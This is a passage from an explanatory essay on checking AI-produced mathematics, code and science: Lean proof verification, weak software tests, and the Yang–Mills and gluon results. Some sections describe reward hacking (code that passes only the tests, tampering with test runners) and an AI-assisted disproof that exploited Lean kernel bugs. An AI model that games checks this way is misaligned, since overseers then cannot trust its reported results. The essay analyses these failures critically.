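You also can't predict from the 9.3% average how many problems the model would solve with more attempts. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts at each would solve about 62% of them. If the model could solve only 372 of the problems, ten attempts would still solve only 9.3%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. In Physics World, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that AI seems to do "a lot better at certain types of maths than others", so the chance of success surely varies a great deal between problems. Running the model again on the 3,600 or so problems it failed to solve would show how much.

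The person who prompts the AI must also find out whether its proof is correct. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Someone has to read the proofs in the rest to check them.

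## When does a passed check fall short of a solution?

A check compares an answer with a specification, such as the formal statement of a theorem or a set of tests for a program. If the specification differs from what people wanted, an answer can pass the check without solving their problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

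That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody will manage to prove the statement and somebody will eventually ask why. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one with Goldbach's conjecture, which proposes that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target be 0. The primes 3 and 3 then pass for every even target from 6 upwards, although they only add up to 6. All six proof checkers in an online Lean tool accepted the proof, but the answer was wrong for all but one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested.

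### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before relying on it:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the software that checks it?

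He posted them eight days before Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them to certify the proof.

The first question was unusually easy because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which takes two lines of code.

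Other theorems are much harder to state. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, although the Goldbach example shows that a wrong definition can also make a theorem easier to prove.

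Compiling the code is simple in principle but can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the whole Riemann proof without an error, and dozens of other people reported compiling it too.

The third question matters because a long library could hide a redefined term or an added axiom, and Lean accepts axioms without proof. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The communities also put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that same statement.

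For the fourth question, the checkers worked on a 62-gigabyte export of the proof, which was plain data and could not run hidden instructions. Lean's kernel, the small core of code that checks each step, accepted the proof, as did several independent checkers. One of them, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

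Claude also wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, but a blind spot shared by the proof and the checker seems unlikely to matter here. Lean's kernel has checked the proof about con-leche, and other programmers built other checkers in different programming languages.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and it had not been formally checked, though another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

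### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question comes from a real case involving the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture proposes that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

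The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that when the kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it built a simpler auxiliary version and dropped some parts of the original before checking them. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

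The main independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, at least in a version a week out of date. That version had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed, and the disproof happened to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence that second checkers are of little use. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. An exploit that gets past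 two checkers needs a bug in each, which is harder to arrange, though the Collatz case shows that it can happen.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). They address the worry that a model under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug in Lean instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. He supervised the writing of con-leche and follows these bugs closely, so his experience is some evidence, but it covers only a few months of very capable models.

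### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It seems to Buzzard that the company published before finishing some of the formal versions.

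The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. A sign error is the sort of mistake that a proof assistant catches, so the withdrawals support formal checking. But as of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the papers with Lean code against the four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

Even when the formal statement matches the paper's main theorem, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Formalising a proof used to be slow work for people. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. An AI system typically starts from the written proof, tries a Lean version, and revises it until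 Lean accepts it, but Lean never compares that version with the written proof.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use school algebra to demonstrate the problem. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write "this argument" in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

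Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. One step of the written proof is an estimate that requires control over four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version requires five, so Lean checked a weaker estimate than the paper claims. In another step, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate can't cite the Lean code as evidence for it.

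They also prove that no computer procedure can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity can be even harder than the halting problem. This result concerns the worst case, and most papers are presumably much easier to translate. As a practical remedy, *Unit* (2026) suggests organising the formal proof so that each named step corresponds to a step in a detailed written proof, which lets a person compare the two side by side. Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because it had no written version at first.

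### Programs that pass their tests

People can also use Lean to prove facts about software, but the proofs cover only the facts that people list. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer let Claude attack a file-compression library that had such proofs. The library held up very well. In about 105 million trial runs, Claude found four inputs that crashed the software and one memory flaw. These came from two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to the conclusion that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. One was in a part of the library that had no specification, and the other was in Lean's own supporting software.

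Most software has only tests to check it. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system proposes a patch, or change to the code, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. In one problem, the program had to send a password to another program that accepts only text. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

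In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps like this systematically. They had language models write patches that were wrong but plausible enough to pass the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches by leading systems that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites lower estimates from two earlier studies. In one, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and in the other, 12.75% of an early system's patches were wrong but passed. The studies covered different systems and checked them in different ways, so the rise does not show that newer models cheat more or program worse.

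The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. If those tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and the original tests had accepted 44% of those wrong patches (16.6 of the 37.8 points). If a model could solve only 10% of a harder set of problems and the tests there were equally weak, only about 20% of the patches that passed would be correct, by the formula given earlier for imperfect verifiers. It is plausible that the tests would be equally weak, because Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests about as often on a harder benchmark.

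Tests that are too strict cause the opposite problem by rejecting correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that before running their main experiment, Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 problems had new tests that depended on details of the official solution, so a correct patch written differently would have failed. They fixed or removed those tests, but the 19.8% figure still depends on how well they did so. OpenAI found the same fault in projects' own tests, since programmers usually write tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

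#### What maintainers would accept

A project may not want a patch even if it works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

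The "roughly half" allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. The researchers therefore counted a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human level. Experienced maintainers disagreed with past decisions about the same code, a little like readers disagreeing about a story, and there is no automatic check for whether code or a story is well written.

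The models were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they couldn't get comments and try again as a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current models may do better.

#### Reward hacking

All of these patches could have been honest mistakes, but a model can also raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In programming, this can mean writing code that handles only the test cases, or interfering with the software that runs or times the tests. If a shortcut works even occasionally during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to use it more often. The same risk arises when a language model does the scoring.

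*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks in which they could take shortcuts. Two Claude models from 2025 never did, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) highlights the contrast with DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero is a version of V3 with much more reinforcement learning against automatic checks. We would expect this difference if such training teaches shortcuts, but it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark. The Claude results show that a model can score highly on these tasks without taking shortcuts. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against averaging rates from different benchmarks, because a model that can see the tests has more opportunities to take shortcuts than one that can't.

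### True but not yet understood

A proof can pass all four of Buzzard's questions and still teach people very little. On 20 November three AI-assisted results appeared on the same day, each with a proof in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them in order of how "digested" they were:

1. **Euler equations:** The mathematicians had written a readable proof that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force.
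2. **Navier–Stokes equations:** The paper for fluids with viscosity was "technically human-readable". Its strategy was clear, namely to build an approximate solution by computer and prove that an exact one lies nearby, but it still needed proper writing up.
3. **Riemann hypothesis:** There was only Lean code.

The three results differ much more in how well anyone understands them than in how certain they are. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expected the third to take some time to digest, but noted that at least Alpöge was available to help. Anthropic's shorter proof and reader's guide followed within a week.

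Digesting a proof involves separating its new ideas from known ones, as well as shortening it. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI's October papers failed to do this. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) treats this sorting as a job for human researchers, who would publish a paper on an AI-generated proof only once they understood it.

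Formal proofs by AI also seem to be less well organised than human ones. A mathematician who needs the same fact fifty times usually proves it once as a lemma and refers back to it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much repetition proofs avoid this way by comparing them with versions in which every lemma is written out in full wherever it is used. The human-built proofs in Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, and AI-written proofs achieved 31%. Leaving out proofs that rely on Lean's automatic tools narrowed the gap to 86% against 55%. Lemmas are often the part of a proof that other mathematicians reuse, so a proof with few of them may be less useful even if it is correct.

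#### AI accounts and human papers

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. For each of six qualities, Ding trained a program to recognise wording typical of that quality. For example, the program that measures how much a text explains its methods was trained to distinguish methods papers from announcements of results. The table gives the average difference between AI accounts and human papers, in units of the spread (standard deviation) among human papers on the same problem.

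| What the text emphasises | AI accounts compared with human papers |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | +1.01 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 |
| Generality | −0.12 (no clear difference) |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 |

If the human scores followed a bell curve, a text 1.18 units below their average would explain its methods less than about 88% of the human papers do. The pattern doesn't depend on any single problem, since leaving out any one of them never reversed a difference.

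These measurements cover only wording, however, so they cannot show whether an explanation is good. The comparison is also uneven because the human papers addressed problems that AI systems later reported solving or advancing. Those papers often had to cover partial results and remaining work, which is less necessary in an account of a finished solution. It would be fairer to compare AI solutions with human solutions of similar problems. The AI accounts also came from only a few groups, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of the difference may reflect how those groups present their work.

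#### Does it matter if nobody understands a proof?

A passed check is enough for some purposes. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without knowing how the proof works. But a famous problem is often valuable mainly for the methods people invent while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) made this argument about the Navier–Stokes equations in early September, shortly before OpenAI's announcement. The answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know from experience when their simulations work. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could come in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances.

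A passed check may also fall short of knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. By that standard, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use, since nobody has time to study every proof. Until recently, though, they could assume that somebody had studied each one. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that if nobody has studied a theorem's proof, it is hard to say in what sense mathematicians as a group know the theorem.

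AI can help with the explaining too, and already does to some extent. The first mathematicians to write about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction used Claude and ChatGPT mostly to decipher the company's paper. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Levent Doğan of Munich, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it doesn't assume this, and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting a result.

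*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) also predicts that AI explanations will improve considerably, but it describes exposition as a "fuzzier" target than correctness, and one that a system could over-optimise. Small imperfections in a human explanation can help the reader. A program can check that a proof is valid, but whether an explanation works depends on who reads it, so training a model to explain mathematics shares some of the difficulties of training it to write stories.

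### Choosing the question

Checkers also don't measure whether a question was worth asking. In the famous cases, people supplied the questions. Riemann posed his hypothesis, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems to attempt. Some people conclude from this that AI lacks real creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who argued, less than a week after the Riemann proof, that no AI has ever come up with a question that important.

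Olle Häggström replies that current AI could hardly have passed this test however creative it was. A problem becomes famous over years, as mathematicians try it, fail, and find connections to other work. The best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year. A question one of them posed this summer might turn out to be important, but nobody could know yet.

This reply rebuts an argument against AI but doesn't offer one in its favour. Ding's finding that AI accounts raise fewer questions for later research is only weak evidence against AI, because people had asked those systems to solve particular problems, not to suggest new ones. Ding proposes checking whether later researchers take up the questions AI systems raise. This would come close to measuring what mathematicians mean by a good question, but it would take years to produce a score.

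## How much of physics and the other natural sciences can be checked this way?

A theorem needs only a valid proof, but a scientific theory can be free of mathematical errors and still describe some universe other than ours. Scientists therefore rely on several kinds of check, which differ greatly in speed and price:

| Check | What it involves | Time per attempt | How a wrong answer gets through |
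|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Checking each step from the assumptions | Seconds to weeks | The assumptions or the statement are wrong |
| Simulation | Computing what a model of the system would do | Minutes to months | The model leaves out something important |
| Existing data | Comparing predictions with old measurements | Often milliseconds | Several hypotheses fit equally well |
| New experiment | Building, mixing, measuring or waiting | Hours to decades | Someone misreads a noisy result |

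A computer can do the first three by itself, at least in principle. The last can be slow. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and it took 48 years and a multibillion-dollar accelerator to find it. Even within physics, standards of evidence differ between fields, and Smidt (2026) argues in *Physics Is Different* that machine learning therefore fits into some fields better than others.

### The Yang–Mills proof

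In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every known force except gravity. In the version for the strong nuclear force, which holds protons together, particles called gluons carry the force. Two beams of light pass through each other because light has no electric charge, but gluons have the charge that the strong force acts on, so they affect one another. This makes the theory much harder to analyse.

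Physicists get good predictions from Yang-Mills theory using approximations and simulations. But 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that nobody had defined the exact theory from axioms and proved that the definition makes sense. A simulation replaces space and time with a grid of points, where every quantity is well defined. The exact theory is supposed to be the limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, but nobody had proved that the results converge to a sensible theory.

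On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the quantum version of "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks, exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI took the proof to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, and Gross formed a committee of five to examine it.

Lean could confirm that the proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee also had to check whether it proved the right theorem. They judged the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

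In March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) gave a Lean proof that a theory whose particles never interact satisfies a standard set of axioms, so satisfying the axioms is not enough. The official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, also requires the theory to behave at short distances as physicists' calculations predict. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) dates the favourable assessment to 10 November, so the human part of the check took five experts about two weeks.

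The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. No proof assistant checks attribution. The committee itself drew criticism for withholding the material while it reviewed the proof. On 25 November it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had also announced the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, including quarks.

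The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A theory has a mass gap if creating anything from empty space takes a fixed minimum energy above zero. Light has no such minimum, because a photon can have as little energy as you like.

Simulations have long indicated that pure Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap, since the lightest particle made only of gluons comes out nearly twice as heavy as a proton. Most physicists find this convincing, but it isn't a proof. Experiments can't settle the question either, because the real world contains quarks, which the pure theory leaves out.

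### A formula guessed from a few cases

In February 2026 a language model helped find a new formula in the same area of physics. The formula gives a scattering amplitude for gluons, a number physicists use to calculate how likely the particles are to interact in a particular way. Each gluon spins in one of two directions, called negative and positive helicity. According to a textbook argument, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero when one gluon is negative and all the others are positive.

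The argument assumes that the gluons' directions and energies have no special alignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), five researchers, two of whom work for OpenAI, found an alignment for which the argument fails. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the complexity of the expressions grew faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

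A pattern in a few cases can mislead. If you put dots on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five dots divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six dots give at most 31 rather than 32.

The gluon formula therefore needed a proof. Another OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors then confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method of calculating amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer. They also checked that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy approaches zero. OpenAI calls the proof "formal", though a member of the Lean forum, quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), noted that the company did not say what language it was written in.

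Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls the result genuinely new but asks how far the method generalises. Later models have done very well on calculations with a definite answer. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished results that would each take a leading physicist about a day to derive. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts that GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to get nearly 90% of them right. When the researchers showed it the official solutions to the rest, it argued that the physicists had made the mistakes. It had in fact solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

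About one in ten of the official, expert-written answers was therefore wrong. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports a similar problem with older tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 32% on one set of research-level problems and 47% on another, but when physicists at Yale regraded the leading physics benchmarks, they found faulty evaluations, and models' regraded scores were close to the maximum.

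### Finding a formula that fits measurements

Derivation starts from known laws. When the law is unknown, a program can search for a formula that fits the measurements. This search, called symbolic regression, works much like program synthesis. The program combines variables, constants and operations such as division and square roots, compares each formula's predictions with the data, and modifies the best formulas. It usually penalises long formulas, because a long enough formula can fit almost any data.

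Suppose someone times the full swing of three pendulums to the nearest hundredth of a second and gets 1.00 seconds for a length of 25 centimetres, 1.42 for 50 centimetres and 2.01 for one metre. The best straight line misses one measurement by 0.05 seconds, far more than the timing error. Making the pendulum four times as long roughly doubles the time, which suggests that the time is proportional to the square root of the length. The formula 2.01√L, with the length L in metres, fits all three measurements to within 0.01 seconds.

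Units can shorten the search. Suppose the program also has the weight's mass in kilograms and the strength of gravity, g, which is 9.81 metres per second squared. Dividing L by g gives seconds squared, so √(L/g) comes out in seconds, as it should. The mass can't appear, because nothing else would cancel the kilograms. Only a multiplying number is left to find, and the measurements put it at about 6.28, or 2π. The formula is therefore

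T = 2π√(L/g).

AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2020, uses units in this way. Given data computed from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, it recovered all 100, while the best earlier software recovered 71. Language models can also propose formulas, but they may have memorized the famous ones. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) disguised familiar equations and added new ones to try to prevent this. The best system of the time recovered 31.5% of them.

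Finding a formula that fits is often easier than knowing whether it is the right one. All four formulas in this table agree with the three measurements, which someone made on Earth with swings of about 5 degrees:

| Formula for the time in seconds | 1 m, small swing | 4 m, small swing | 1 m, 60° swing | 1 m, small swing, on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.497 + 2.18L − 0.667L² | 2.01 | −1.45 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
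| 2.01√L | 2.01 | 4.02 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2π√(L/g) | 2.01 | 4.01 | 2.01 | 4.94 |
| 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16), where θ is the angle in radians | 2.01 | 4.01 | 2.14 | 4.94 |
| *What a real pendulum does* | 2.01 | 4.01 | 2.15 | 4.94 |

A penalty on length would probably rule out the first formula because it has three fitted constants, even if nobody noticed that it predicts a negative time. But the same penalty favours 2.01√L, which is badly wrong on the Moon. Neither more computing nor a thousand more small swings on Earth can separate the other three formulas. Someone has to take measurements under conditions where their predictions differ, for example by letting the pendulum swing wider. A program can work out which measurement would separate them best, but for an unknown law nobody can fill in the last row of the table in advance.

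### Experiments and automated laboratories

Some experiments come close to being checkable problems. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the model used the results of each round to design the next. The cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method. The problem suits a search because the laboratory can test many mixtures at once and give each a numerical score. The protein glows, so a machine can easily measure how much a mixture has produced. The experiments covered only that protein.

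Testing a medical hypothesis usually takes much longer. Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Peltz chose two other drugs himself, and neither reduced scarring.

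That is encouraging but weak evidence that the AI chose better. If exactly two of the five options work, someone picking three at random will pick both of them 30% of the time. A drug that works on laboratory tissue may still fail in patients, and finding out takes years of trials.

#### The A-Lab dispute

Automated experiments also need an automatic way to read the results. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new inorganic materials. Its targets were crystals that simulations had predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target, and if too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target materials in 17 days.

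In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One problem was that the simulations assumed perfectly ordered crystals, with each element in its own set of positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so the software could easily confuse them. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that were already known.

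The Berkeley team defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, while accepting that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully. The robots could evidently make materials without help, but both automatic checks could miss disorder in the crystals, because the software compared the products with the ordered crystals that the simulations had assumed.

#### More hypotheses than experiments can sort

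Even a carefully interpreted experiment lets through far more errors than a proof assistant. In many fields, researchers accept a result if luck alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. As with any imperfect verifier, these errors matter most when correct answers are rare. If 1% of an AI system's hypotheses are true and the experiments detect 80% of those, only about 14% of the hypotheses confirmed at the 5% threshold will be true.

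Particle physicists avoid this by claiming a discovery only when the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong is about one in 3.5 million. At that level, testing a thousand hypotheses would almost never produce a false confirmation. But random errors shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, so reaching the stricter standard takes about six times as many measurements.

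Most theories of quantum gravity, which try to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, cannot be tested directly with today's accelerators. That would take collisions nearly a million billion times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful one. AI can produce consistent theories that nobody can test, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 points out in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). It also reports that the number of new papers on high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. The number of experiments that could test the theories in these papers has not grown as fast.

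### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can do this kind of science (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The answer is easy to check against existing data. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and by 1911 astronomers had known for decades that it rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity adds a rotation, in radians per orbit, of

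6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.0000005 radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

But in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had found a simpler formula that fitted Mercury just as well. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Hall changed the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which also gives 43 arcseconds. A symbolic regression program working only from Mercury's orbit could easily have returned Hall's formula. Measurements of the Moon counted against it, because the same exponent would make the Moon's orbit rotate by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, which astronomers did not see.

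General relativity also made a new prediction, that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's unfinished theory of 1911 had predicted about half that. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned them. If they had succeeded, the result would probably have contradicted his prediction. British expeditions measured the bending in 1919, and the results favoured the completed theory.

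The harder part of Hassabis's test is deciding what to ask the system. Many astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit by unseen matter, such as a planet or a cloud of dust. Einstein started instead from the conflict between special relativity and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and from the fact that a person in free fall feels no weight. These led him to a theory in which matter curves space and time. A system asked to explain Mercury's orbit might reasonably propose dust, but asking it for a theory of gravity as curved space and time would give away Einstein's main idea.

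The scoring can also rely too much on hindsight. If the system produces 10,000 theories, an examiner with a modern textbook can pick out general relativity, which nobody could have done in 1911. A fairer test would require the system to choose one theory and specify what observation would support it. The exact cut-off date also matters, because Einstein's 1911 paper already contained part of the idea.

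Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter and which form of a question to tackle. Physics World quotes Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that asking questions is "at least so far, 100% our domain". He also says that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one.

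Hassabis's test would bear directly on this, because general relativity was far from the consensus in 1911. If a system found it without hints, Ginsberg's claim would be very hard to defend. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might be unable to think of new questions, or might not have read enough to understand the existing ones. There is little text from that period to learn from. Ranke-4B, a small language model from 2025 with a version trained only on text from before 1913, learned from about 80 billion fragments of text, while large modern models learn from tens of trillions.

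## How good is fiction and poetry by language models, and who can tell?

No measurement can settle whether a poem is good, so researchers who want to know how well language models write ask people to read the results, usually without telling them who wrote each piece. The readers' judgments have depended heavily on who the readers were and how the researchers set up the model.

### Poems in the style of Shakespeare

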